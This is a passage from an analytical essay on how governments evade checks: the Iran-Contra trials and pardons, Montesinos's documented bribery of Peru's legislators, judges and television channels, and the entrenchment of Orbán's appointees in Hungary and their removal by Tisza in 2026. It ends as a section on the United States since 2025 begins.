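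This rule is very hard to satisfy when a witness wants to help the defendant. At a hearing before Poindexter's trial, North said he could no longer separate his own memories from what Poindexter had told Congress. The trial judge thought he was lying and let him testify, but the appeals court held that even a lie would not prove his memory was untainted. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* records one appeals judge's objection that future defendants would need only "a well timed case of amnesia." Congress got a public account of the affair within months, but both convictions were lost as a result.

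The administration could also block charges by refusing to declassify evidence. It did this in North's case, which forced Walsh to drop the central conspiracy charge. It did so again in the case of Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica. Walsh believed the information was already public in both cases. The law left the final decision on disclosure to the attorney general, even though judges appointed independent counsels because the attorney general might have a conflict of interest.

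On 24 December 1992, less than a month before he left office, President Bush pardoned Weinberger, McFarlane, Fiers and three other officials. Weinberger's trial on charges that included perjury was less than two weeks away, and his lawyers had said they might call Bush as a witness. Bush had been Reagan's vice president and had attended briefings on the arms sales. In December 1992, Walsh also learned that Bush had kept a diary and had not handed it over, despite requests since 1987.

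In *Grant of Executive Clemency* (1992), Bush wrote that the men he pardoned had acted out of patriotism and had already suffered heavy losses to their savings and careers. He objected to "the criminalization of policy differences" and argued that critics should hold the president responsible in "the voting booth, not the courtroom." Walsh replied that lying to Congress is a crime whatever the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walsh Urges Restoring Special Counsel Law*.

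Bush was right that voters should settle disputes over policy, but they need to know what the policy is. Reagan won his last election in November 1984, two years before the public learned of the affair. Bush ran in 1988 and 1992, and investigators learned of his diary only after he lost the second election.

The pardons probably weakened deterrence, though a single case can't show by how much. In the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Walsh Response to Bush Pardon*, Walsh argued that powerful people with powerful allies could now commit serious crimes "without consequence." This overstates it, since years of investigation and legal bills are a real punishment. But an official deciding whether to lie to Congress for a president could now expect that a pardon might follow, especially if a trial would also embarrass the president. Some of the damage to careers was also temporary. Elliott Abrams, a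 State Department official who was pardoned after pleading guilty to withholding information from Congress, later held senior posts under two presidents.

Congress closed some of the legal gaps in 1991. It banned retroactive findings and required each finding to state whether anyone outside the government would fund the operation or play a significant part in it. Presidents could still delay telling Congress about an operation, as long as they did so in a "timely fashion."

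## Montesinos in Peru and the bribery of judges, legislators and television, 1990–2000

In the 1990s Peru had an elected Congress, a Supreme Court, an elections board and private television channels that could check the president's power. Vladimiro Montesinos, an unelected adviser to President Alberto Fujimori, gained control over most of them by paying the people who ran them. He bribed enough legislators to give Fujimori a majority in Congress. He kept receipts and filmed many of the payments, so researchers know roughly what he paid to control each institution.

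### An adviser in charge of an intelligence service

Fujimori was a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990. Inflation exceeded 7,000 percent a year, and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was waging an insurgency in which about 69,000 people eventually died. Montesinos was a former army officer who had been expelled on charges of selling secret documents to the United States and then became a defence lawyer for drug traffickers. He won Fujimori's trust by defending Fujimori's wife in a property case and advising on the election campaign.

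Montesinos ran the National Intelligence Service, known by its Spanish initials as the SIN, although other men held the title of chief and Fujimori insisted that Montesinos was only his personal legal adviser. In October 1990, three months into Fujimori's term, a US Army intelligence report relayed a warning from Peruvian officers that "the intelligence apparatus is in effect running the state." Tamara Feinstein (2000) of the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, released the report.

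In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which gave him control over the judges. Elections resumed, and he won a second term in 1995. That year he introduced a judicial "reform" that let the government dismiss judges it classed as provisional. By 1997 provisional judges made up 73 percent of the judiciary.

Congress did not supervise the SIN's secret budget, which grew more than fiftyfold between 1990 and 2000. According to *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004), the main study of Montesinos's methods, the budget had reached about $1.5 million a month by 2000, and Montesinos could spend $1.1 million of that without justifying it to anyone. The Interior Ministry and the military gave him about $750,000 a month more in unrecorded cash, and he took money from state contracts and illegal arms deals. *U.S. Shrugged Off Corruption, Abuse in Service of Drug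 War*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the CIA also gave him at least $10 million over the decade for anti-drug work. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, said that the SIN received $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000. If she was right, an audit of the official budget would have covered less than a fifth of the money.

Montesinos controlled the armed forces mainly through patronage. He was in charge of promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of the appointees had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law.

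### What he paid

McMillan and Zoido compiled the amounts Montesinos paid in bribes from 1998 to 2000, when his main goal was to win Fujimori a third term. They used transcripts of 66 recorded meetings, signed receipts that a journalist gave them, reports of congressional inquiries and their own interviews. Some of their figures depend on the word of Montesinos or his bookkeeper. Congress holds more than 1,600 of the videotapes, but only a fraction are public.

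| Who he paid | Usual monthly price | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | $5,000–$20,000 each | Under $300,000 | 10 of 69, for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 each | About $250,000 | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Television channels | $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

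A legislator's official pay in 1995 was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. One legislator, Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar, got $50,000 a month after three weeks of bargaining, with advice from her husband, a mayor. Legislators who changed sides signed a receipt, a request to join Fujimori's party and a pledge on congressional notepaper. In one pledge, the signatory promised to take instructions directly from whoever held the document.

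Montesinos also paid people who were supposed to oversee him or the election. Ernesto Gamarra, a member of a congressional committee investigating the sources of Montesinos's money, took a bribe to steer the investigation elsewhere. Montesinos offered a Supreme Court justice the presidency of the elections board and an extra $10,000 a month. Another member of the board negotiated jobs for his wife and son. The board's judges allowed Fujimori to run for a third term despite the constitutional limit.

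The total for judges is the least reliable figure in the table. The receipts add up to about $100,000 a month, and the rest is an estimate for 26 judges whose payments are unknown. The television total is less uncertain, but McMillan and Zoido give conflicting figures for Channel 5. They write that it received about $500,000 a month, like Channel 2, which would bring the total for the three largest channels to only $2.5 million a month. But they also list a $9 million deal with Channel 5. If that covered six months, as the contracts with the other two did, the monthly total would be $3.5 million. Either way, television cost Montesinos roughly ten times as much as the judges or the legislators.

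### Deals that no court would enforce

Montesinos could not sue a bribe-taker who pocketed the money and did nothing. His contract with Channel 2 dealt with this problem partly by setting a monthly schedule. At the start of each month, he paid the channel $500,000 and it gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done its part. The letter worked as a deposit that the channel would lose if it cheated. In return for the payments, the channel let him review each day's news before broadcast and agreed not to air anything on politics without his written approval.

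Monthly payments gave people a reason to stay loyal, because anyone who defected would lose the later instalments. Montesinos also checked that he was getting what he had paid for by tapping the telephones of enemies and allies and having his staff time how many minutes of news coverage were for and against the government. He told associates that he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news.

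The videotapes also let Montesinos threaten the people he bribed. A legislator who accused him of bribery would be confessing to a crime, and Montesinos had film of him taking the cash. Montesinos could not release the film without incriminating himself, so neither had much reason to talk while the arrangement was profitable. Montesinos still had the advantage, because he held the tapes and, at least for Channel 2, the only copy of the contract, so a bribe-taker who talked would have had little proof.

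McMillan and Zoido point out that Montesinos could carry out this threat only if everything collapsed. The threat was therefore poorly suited to disciplining one disobedient judge, but it helped him keep his own position. Fujimori had the formal authority to dismiss him throughout the decade, but Montesinos would then have had much less to lose by releasing tapes that could end Fujimori's presidency. Nixon had a similar fear about Hoover, but Montesinos had deliberately collected the evidence.

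He was dealing with more than 1,600 people, and he probably also kept the records to remember what each had promised. But anyone who could get into the office could take the records, which was also a weakness of the FBI's files.

### Was television the strongest check?

McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of the bribes Montesinos paid that television was the strongest check on the government. This is an inference from revealed preference, which means judging what someone values by what he is willing to pay. They argue that judges and opposition politicians restrain a government mainly through the threat of exposure, and television exposes misconduct to the most people. Television also makes the misconduct common knowledge, so each viewer can expect others to protest too.

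They write V(M, J) for the value to Montesinos of controlling the media (M = 1) and the judiciary (J = 1), with zero meaning no control. They claim that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, so controlling the media was valuable by itself and more valuable if he also controlled the judges. They also claim that V(0, 1) = 0, so controlling the judges had no value to him without the media.

The prices alone cannot establish this, because a price shows only the minimum that something is worth to the buyer. Controlling television was worth at least $3 million a month to Montesinos, but controlling Congress may have been worth far more to him than the $300,000 he paid.

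Montesinos could bribe legislators cheaply largely because he could choose among them. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve members who changed parties, so none of them could threaten to end the majority by leaving alone. He paid five others to stay in their own parties as informants. He could not choose among television channels in the same way, because any hostile channel could expose him whatever the others did.

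Suppose controlling Congress and controlling television were each worth $5 million a month to Montesinos. If he needs ten votes and thirty legislators would accept $10,000 each, he can refuse anyone who asks for more, and Congress costs him $100,000. If he needs all three big channels, each owner can demand a large share of the $5 million. Television would then cost many times more than Congress, although both were worth the same to him. McMillan and Zoido give this bargaining power as one of their two explanations for the price gap. To the extent that it explains the gap, the gap is weaker evidence of how strongly each institution restrained the government.

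The recipients' wealth also affected the size of the bribes. A few thousand dollars a month could double or triple a judge's income, but it would hardly have interested the owner of a television channel. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt, which reportedly made their owners more willing to take bribes.

The government had also weakened the courts before the period that the data cover, and it doesn't need to pay a large bribe to a judge it can dismiss. The army shows more clearly why the size of a bribe is a poor measure of an institution's power to threaten the government. Montesinos controlled the army mostly through promotions, so a ranking by cash bribes would place it near the bottom. But the army could remove the government by force, which a television channel could not, and army officers had attempted a coup against Fujimori in November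 1992.

Judges whom Montesinos could bribe cheaply also helped him control television. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, reported that Montesinos's income far exceeded his government salary. Ivcher later said he had already turned down a $19 million bribe. The Interior Ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship, which by law he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who were beholden to Montesinos. Montesinos could silence a channel by force, but he needed a judge to do it, and the seizure led to protests in Lima and condemnation from Peru's bishops and the US House of Representatives.

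What Montesinos said and how he spent his time are better evidence of television's importance. He dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, but said he worried about Channel 4 because it reached two million people. A general told a meeting in 1999, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." These remarks show that the regime feared television more than newspapers, but not whether it feared television more than Congress or the army.

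The prices better support the narrower conclusion that a check is expensive to disable when any one of several people can trigger it, because the official has to bribe or frighten all of them. A check that needs a majority vote is cheaper to disable, because he can bribe the members who will accept the least and ignore the rest. Honest legislators and judges could still have spoken out alone, but Montesinos controlled most of the media, so few people would have heard them.

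### The tape that got out

The regime was already losing support by 2000. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 percent since 1998, and the election that May, which most observers thought Fujimori had rigged, set off street protests. Then Pinchi Pinchi, the bookkeeper, took a tape from Montesinos's office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's party. The tape reached two other congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico had been a television journalist until Montesinos paid Channel 9 $50,000 to fire him and a colleague.

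Olivera showed the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But Canal N, a small cable channel, broadcast it repeatedly. Montesinos had not bought Canal N, perhaps because it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. He might have failed if he had tried, because the channel's owner, *El Comercio*, was financially sound and had belonged to one family since 1898. Activists set up large screens in the streets so that people without cable could watch.

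The other channels soon showed the tape too. Their silence had been worth millions while it kept viewers from learning about the bribes, but little once so many people had seen or heard about the tape on Canal N. Kouri drew more attention to the tape by claiming on television that the money was a personal loan.

When Fujimori threatened to fire him, Montesinos said he could "set the prairie on fire," apparently with his other tapes. The threat no longer protected him, because keeping him had also become dangerous for Fujimori. The chronology in Feinstein (2002), *The Peruvian Townsend Commission Report and Declassified U.S. Documentation*, shows how quickly the government then collapsed. Fujimori asked Montesinos to quit on 15 September and dissolved the SIN the next day. Montesinos left the country on 23 September. Fujimori fled to Japan in November and resigned by fax, and Congress removed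 him from office on 21 November. Montesinos was arrested in Venezuela in June 2001.

This sequence fits the claim that the judges were of little use to Montesinos without television. But removing anyone from power also required an insider to steal the tape, opposition politicians to publicise it, and Congress to act. People had accused the government of corruption for years, and each time Montesinos had confused the story with denials and counter-accusations, which he could not do with a film of himself handing over cash.

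Exposure does not always bring down a government. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where secret recordings released in 2000 captured President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people protested, but he stayed in power. His survival in office is weak evidence against the importance of television, because he still controlled the Ukrainian channels and the transcripts circulated on the internet.

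The US government had known for years that Montesinos taped most of his meetings, so its embassy called the tape "clearly authentic" the day after the broadcast. The government had plenty of information about him, but it also wanted his help against drug trafficking. In a 1999 cable, the embassy called him the "go to guy" on any key issue, other than the president.

### The trials

About 1,600 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their part in the network. Some of Montesinos's subordinates testified against him in return for shorter sentences, ending the mutual protection that had kept them quiet.

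The courts also had to decide whether Montesinos worked for Fujimori or controlled him. Montesinos had boasted that the president was "completely malleable," but he testified that he had made the payoffs on Fujimori's behalf. According to CTV News, Fujimori argued at one trial that he had known nothing of the money and that Montesinos was using it to win support for a coup against him. But in September 2009, Páez (2009) reported in *Fujimori Admits Wiretapping, Bribery*, he pleaded guilty to bribing legislators, tapping opponents' telephones and buying a cable news channel with public funds. He received a six-year sentence, to run concurrently with a 25-year sentence for murders and kidnappings by military death squads.

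Fujimori's lawyer said he had pleaded guilty because he did not expect a fair trial. The plea spared his daughter Keiko, who was preparing to run for president, months of testimony about corruption. But a court had already convicted him of paying Montesinos $15 million in state funds, and the bribes had secured his majority in Congress and his re-election. Fujimori probably knew and approved of the bribes' main purpose, even if he didn't know about every deal. Together, the two men escaped oversight by Congress and the courts, while Montesinos also made himself very hard for Fujimori to dismiss.

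Some economists have defended the regime, arguing that Fujimori restored order and growth by entrenching himself through Montesinos's deals, and that this was "probably efficient" given Peru's weak institutions. In a draft of their study, McMillan and Zoido reply that the government had captured the Shining Path's leader in 1992, years before the bribes they document. Their reply is convincing for the bribes of 1998 to 2000, which served mainly to keep Fujimori in office. It applies less to the early 1990s, when the insurgency was still a serious threat.

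Some of the damage remained after Fujimori and Montesinos lost power. Alejandro Toledo, the next elected president, said in 2004 that he could not remove corrupt judges because the law now protected the courts from presidents.

Montesinos is still in prison, serving sentences for killings by a death squad, not for bribery. He had expected to be released in 2026, and some supporters were already promoting him as an adviser to Keiko Fujimori, who is now president. In November 2026, a divided court ruled that he must serve two of his sentences consecutively, up to the legal maximum of 35 years (Romero Calle, 2026: *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037*). Prosecutors had supported his request to merge them.

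## Hungary under Orbán and after, 2010–2026

Viktor Orbán won his majority at the polls, whereas Montesinos had to bribe legislators to give Fujimori one in Peru. In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally took about 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament. The country had been through a severe financial crisis, and BTI, a German index of how countries are governed, attributes the victory to widespread anger with the Socialist-led government. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, which Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

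Orbán's governments used their parliamentary majority to put allies in charge of nearly every body that could check them, mostly by passing laws. In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz and won an even larger majority. Tisza then had to decide how much to rely on the same methods to undo Orbán's changes.

### Rules that outlast a majority

In 1995 a coalition of Socialists and liberals, which also held two-thirds of the seats, tried to limit its own power by adding a rule that four-fifths of the members had to approve the procedure for writing a new constitution. But the coalition did not protect the rule against amendment. Fidesz repealed it in 2010 with the usual two-thirds vote, and in April 2011 the governing parties adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with only their own votes.

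The Fundamental Law greatly extended the use of *cardinal laws*, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts about 35 areas that these laws covered, including parts of tax and family policy. Fidesz could change them at will while it held two-thirds of the seats, but a successor government with 55 percent would have needed Fidesz's consent.

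Many senior officials also received terms of six, nine or twelve years, compared with parliament's four. Fidesz chose nearly all of them, so the long terms would protect its loyalists if it lost power. Before 2010, candidates for the Constitutional Court needed support from several parties. Fidesz dropped this requirement, enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen, and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. If the fifteen terms expire at even intervals, a new government must wait more than six years to replace a majority of the judges.

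In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay. Parliament responded by taking away most of the court's power to review laws on taxes and public spending.

András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, criticised the government's plans for the judiciary. The new constitution renamed his court the Kúria, and its transitional rules ended his six-year term three and a half years early. A new law required the court's president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's seventeen years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count towards this.

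About a decade later, parliament changed the rules again so that Zsolt András Varga could take the post. Varga had almost no experience as a judge, and the judiciary opposed him. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) reports that Varga filled Kúria vacancies with judges friendly to Orbán and could decide which judges heard each case. A court president with this power does not need to control every judge. If one panel in five reliably favours the government, he can send it the few cases the government cares about and let the other panels decide the rest honestly.

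Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was chief prosecutor from 2010 to 2025, when he became president of the Constitutional Court. Scheppele writes that Polt never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle, no matter how visible the corruption was.

Allied businessmen bought up much of the press, and Scheppele puts the share of media outlets in loyal hands at 80 percent. In 2018 several owners donated hundreds of outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. State advertising helped keep these outlets in business. The government also handed 21 universities and other public property to foundations run by its allies. Public auditors could not inspect the foundations, and citizens could not get their records through freedom-of-information requests. These foundations were proxies in the sense used earlier, except that parliament had created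 them openly by law.

Scheppele lists many of the officials whom Tisza inherited in 2026.

| Office | End of the holder's term | Power over a new government |
|---|---|---|
| President of the republic | 2029 | Could send laws to the Constitutional Court, and dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 | Led the court that could strike down laws |
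| President of the Kúria | 2030 | Could decide which judges heard each case |
| Chair of the Budget Council | 2029 | Could veto the budget with one other member |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 | Sat on the Budget Council |
| Head of the State Audit Office | 2034 | Sat on the Budget Council |
| President of the media regulator | 2030 | Could punish media outlets |

### Lawful steps and their combined effect

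Scheppele, a Princeton scholar and one of Orbán's most persistent critics, named this method in a 2018 article, *Autocratic Legalism*. It is a form of executive aggrandizement in which the leader uses his electoral mandate to change the law and follows the correct procedure at almost every step. The legal scholar Ozan Varol had described a related pattern in *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015). He argued that open repression brought rulers foreign pressure after the Cold War, so they turned to tools that democracies also use, such as libel suits, election laws, surveillance laws and prosecutions for ordinary crimes. Foreign observers who look for open repression miss these methods, and their approval can shield the ruler from criticism.

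Varol's account depends more on concealment, so it fits Hungary less well. Fidesz published its laws, and Scheppele and others were describing their likely effect by 2012. The harder problem was that no institution had both the task of judging the laws as a whole and the power to stop them.

Hungary's budget rules combined several features found in other countries. Many countries have a council of experts that comments on the budget, though few give it a veto. Deadlines for passing a budget and long terms for central bankers and auditors are common. In Hungary, two of the three members of the Budget Council could veto a budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by 31 March. Orbán's side had chosen all three council members and the president, who together could have forced a new government into an early election within a year of its victory. Scheppele writes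 in one place that the president would have had to dissolve parliament, but elsewhere she describes it as his choice, as Gizińska does. The officials never used these powers to force an election, so it is unknown whether they would have.

The danger of the council's veto came from the dissolution clause and from who held the posts. Reviewed alone, the veto could have looked like a rule about fiscal discipline. The Constitutional Court could compare a law with the constitution, but Fidesz could rewrite the constitution. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, could ask whether a particular Hungarian law broke a particular EU rule. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, examined the new constitution as a whole and criticised it. But it can only give opinions, and Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi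 vélt igazát*, points out that Fidesz ignored them while in government.

### The European Union's slow response

In 2011 Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them, including many court presidents. The European Commission challenged this as age discrimination, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in November 2012. The court treated the judges as employees whom the state had retired too early and did not address who had chosen their replacements. By then the government had already filled many of the posts.

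The EU's founding treaty has a broader procedure, Article 7, for countries that endanger democracy or the rule of law. The European Parliament started it against Hungary only in September 2018. Every other member state has to agree that there is a serious and persistent breach before the EU can suspend a country's voting rights. Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, promised to block such a decision against Hungary.

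Many European politicians also had little reason to press the matter. Until 2021 Fidesz belonged to the largest group in the European Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party, which benefited from Fidesz's votes. These politicians could see what Orbán intended, since he had spoken openly in 2014 of building an "illiberal state."

The EU gained more leverage from a new rule that allowed it to withhold funds from countries where weak courts or corruption put its budget at risk. The Commission began using the rule against Hungary days after Orbán's fourth consecutive election victory in April 2022. That December, twelve and a half years after Orbán had taken office, the EU froze billions of euros. That year it also shut many Hungarian universities out of its exchange and research programmes because of the foundations that controlled them.

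The Commission weakened its position in December 2023 by releasing about €10 billion just before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. In April 2026 about €17 billion was still frozen, according to the Centre for European Reform's *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (2026). Tisza made unlocking this money its main economic promise, so the freeze probably helped defeat Orbán, but it is hard to say how much because the economy was also doing badly for other reasons.

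### Fidesz's defence

Fidesz and its supporters argue that Hungarians knew what Orbán was doing and kept voting for him. Orbán called his 2010 victory a "revolution at the voting booths." *Trojan Horse*, an essay in The European Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to him, says he governed "in strong obedience to the popular will" and cites overwhelming public support for his refusal to take in migrants.

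There was also a reasonable case for a new constitution. The old one was formally an amended version of a communist text of 1949, and its preamble described it as temporary. Some of the changes had a basis in conservative political thought. *Radicalised Conservatism in the Hungarian Constitution* (Cohen, 2024) analyses the justifications for them, which include the importance of the traditional family, individuals' duties to their community, and limits on judges' power to overrule elected politicians. Fidesz also often said that other European countries had similar rules.

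Orbán's defenders can also point out that he conceded defeat quickly in 2026 and moved out of his office on schedule. Critics who had written off Hungarian democracy have to take into account that elections were still an effective check on him.

Fidesz's claim to a mandate is weaker for constitutional change than for ordinary policy, because it had not campaigned in 2010 on writing a new constitution. In 2014 and 2018 it won two-thirds of the seats with less than half of the party-list vote, under an electoral law it had written itself. Its majority kept changing the electoral rules, usually shortly before an election. *The 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections* (Priebus, 2026) lists a higher threshold for running a national party list (2020), new district boundaries (2024) and the end of limits on campaign spending (2025).

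More fundamentally, the mandate argument can't justify entrenchment. If an election victory gives a party the right to govern as voters wish, the next winner has the same right. The voters of 2022 could choose a government for four years, but they had no better claim than the voters of 2026 to decide who should run the audit office until 2034.

### How Fidesz lost

In early 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who had helped cover up child abuse. She resigned, and Judit Varga, the former justice minister who had countersigned the pardon, left politics too. The next day Varga's former husband, Péter Magyar, a member of Fidesz, accused the government of corruption in an interview on an independent YouTube channel. He soon took over a dormant party, Tisza. Media loyal to the government ignored or attacked him, so he campaigned in person and visited more than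 700 towns and villages.

On 12 April 2026, with a record turnout of almost 80 percent, Tisza won 53 percent of the party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz and its ally fell from 135 seats to 52. The electoral law, which had strongly favoured Fidesz, now favoured Tisza. Sadurski (2026) observes in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the result was nearly the reverse of 2022, when Fidesz won 68 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote.

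Sadurski attributes this to the law's generous "victor's compensation", which adds some of a winning candidate's surplus votes to the party's national list. But Priebus reports that the compensation gave Tisza only six extra seats. Without them, Tisza would still have had 135, two more than it needed to amend the constitution. Most of the advantage came from the single-member districts, where Tisza won 96 of 106.

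A two-thirds majority could undo almost all of Fidesz's entrenchment, so the arrangements mainly threatened a successor with a smaller majority. Such a government could have faced the same problems as Poland's, where the Law and Justice party lost power in 2023 to a coalition that could not override the president or amend the constitution. Scheppele finds that the Polish government has made only modest gains in nearly three years because a president and a constitutional court loyal to Law and Justice keep blocking its reforms.

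### The July amendment

Magyar called on Fidesz's appointees to resign, starting with President Tamás Sulyok. The chief prosecutor eventually resigned, but most refused. Sulyok said the new government needed checks and balances. Scheppele replied that none of these officials had shown any interest in checks while Fidesz was in power. She expected Sulyok and the Constitutional Court to block the most important reforms.

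Sulyok did not do so. Priebus reported in the summer that Sulyok had signed every law parliament had passed. One, in June, was a constitutional amendment that bars anyone who has been prime minister for eight years or more from holding the office again. The limit counts earlier terms, so Orbán cannot return to the office, but it will also apply to Magyar.

The government published a much larger amendment, the seventeenth, on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July. The amendment did the following:

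- It ended Sulyok's term and let parliament elect a successor until a new constitution takes effect, for at most five years.
- It restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed Polt and three others, and cut future terms from twelve years to nine.
- It returned the court's power to review tax and budget laws, and let the judges elect their own president.
- It took taxation, public finances and some other subjects out of the cardinal laws, and abolished the Budget Council's veto.
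- It gave judges more say in choosing the head of the Kúria, whose term fell from nine years to six.
- It barred anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again.
- It wrote into the constitution a new office to recover public assets that people had acquired unlawfully.

Sulyok had five days to sign. The government said it would start proceedings to remove him if he refused or sent the amendment to the Constitutional Court. An amendment Fidesz passed in 2013 already barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Many democrats criticised that restriction at the time, but in 2026 it protected Magyar's changes from review. Sulyok signed, and his term ended on 20 July.

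Parliament elected András Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed in 2011, as Hungary's new president. He was the only candidate, and the vote was 140 to 6 (Ágoston 2026, *Megszavazta az Országgyűlés, Baka András Magyarország új köztársasági elnöke*).

### Repairing checks or repeating the method

The government argues that the ordinary procedures for removing officials depended on institutions that Fidesz had captured. Parliament could have impeached Sulyok, but the Constitutional Court would have decided the case, and Fidesz had chosen its judges. The government also accuses Sulyok of failing in his duty to guard the constitution under Orbán. About 70 percent of respondents in polls supported his removal.

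Three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had long criticised Orbán, accept part of this case. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) argue that officials who are protected from dismissal check the government in a healthy democracy but can prop up the old regime after a system like Orbán's ends. They think it can be right to remove such officials if the government justifies each removal, consults widely, keeps the measure proportionate and chooses their successors through an independent process.

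The amendment did poorly by that standard. A single sentence among its miscellaneous provisions ended Sulyok's term, and the official explanation gave little reason beyond an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters." Human Rights Watch, in *Hungary* (2026), also objected to the five-day consultation and the lack of due process. It compared the new age limit for constitutional judges with Fidesz's forced retirements of 2011. The comparison is fair about the motive, since Magyar had said openly that he wanted Polt out and Polt was 70. But Tisza was restoring a limit that had existed until 2013, when Fidesz abolished it so that its preferred judges could stay.

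The same amendment also weakened the case for removing Sulyok by abolishing the Budget Council's veto. His power to dissolve parliament was dangerous mainly in combination with that veto. He could still have delayed laws by sending them to the Constitutional Court, but he had not yet done so. Waiting for him to obstruct something important would have been risky, because nearly €10 billion of the frozen EU money depended on reforms and was due to expire at the end of August. The government could have removed the veto first and dealt with the president later, through the new constitution it was already promising.

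A 2016 ruling in Baka's own case supports the same conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated his rights by ending his term early through constitutional rules that he could not challenge in court. The ruling does not settle Sulyok's case, because a president, unlike a judge, is a political officeholder. But Gizińska notes that future majorities could use the same method against other officials, such as the chief prosecutor or the head of the State Audit Office.

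Several parts of the amendment do restrain Tisza. The Constitutional Court can now strike down its tax and budget laws, and eleven of the fifteen judges Fidesz chose kept their seats. Fidesz had moved subjects into cardinal laws, which need a two-thirds majority to change, and the amendment takes subjects out. This gives Tisza no new power while it holds 141 seats, but it lets later governments with smaller majorities, including a future Fidesz government, change those policies.

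The limit on members of parliament is much harder to defend, and Fazekas and colleagues call it the amendment's most problematic provision. Of the 52 members from Fidesz and its ally, 22 cannot stand at the next election. Tisza's members are all newcomers, so those who entered parliament in 2026 will not reach the limit before 2038. Even if the rule treats everyone alike in the long run, at the next election it will affect almost entirely the opposition. It also restricts voters, who might want to re-elect an experienced critic of the government.

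The lawyers also criticized the changes to the courts. They would have preferred to end the terms of all constitutional judges chosen by a single party, a clearer principle than age, and to give the opposition a real say in choosing their successors, which the amendment did not do. They also thought it unwise to let judges vote on whether to remove Varga, the head of the Kúria. If a majority voted against him but fell short of the expected two-thirds threshold, he would stay in office without the judges' confidence.

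Fidesz called the amendment "constitutional revenge." McCarthy (2026), in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, a brief from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that Magyar has no mandate to weaken barriers that helped protect Hungary's sovereignty against the EU. In October Fidesz gave the Venice Commission a legal analysis, which Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) summarises. Fidesz argued that the term limits restrict voters' freedom and that the asset-recovery office has very wide powers while people have few ways to appeal its decisions. Fidesz had itself spent sixteen years arguing that two-thirds of the seats justified almost any change to the constitution, but its complaint about appeals still deserves an answer, because courts should be able to review the decisions of an office that can take property.

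The Venice Commission has again moved more slowly than events. Sulyok asked for its opinion around the start of June, and the commission first promised an urgent review. On 13 July, the day parliament passed the amendment, his office announced that the commission would follow its ordinary procedure instead, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026). The commission postponed the matter again after the Hungarian government also asked it for advice on writing a new constitution. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reported that it would take up the opinion on 11–12 December, nearly five months after Sulyok left office.

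In early December the government published a draft law on how to prepare the new constitution. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) describes a forty-member body with seats for the governing party, the opposition, civil society groups, universities and professional institutions. The political scientist Gábor Török saw restraint in the proposal but noted that the body could not make decisions, because the government would write the final text. Tisza has enough seats to adopt that text without opposition votes. It has previously said it also plans to hold a referendum, which Fidesz did not do in 2011.

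## The United States since 2025 and the removal of internal watchdogs

President Donald Trump began dismissing officials in the week he returned to office in January 2025, and the courts decided afterwards how much of this was lawful. Orbán, by contrast, usually changed Hungary's laws before he replaced the officials they protected. Trump had no two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution, so he relied on the president's powers to dismiss officials, choose temporary replacements and withhold money.

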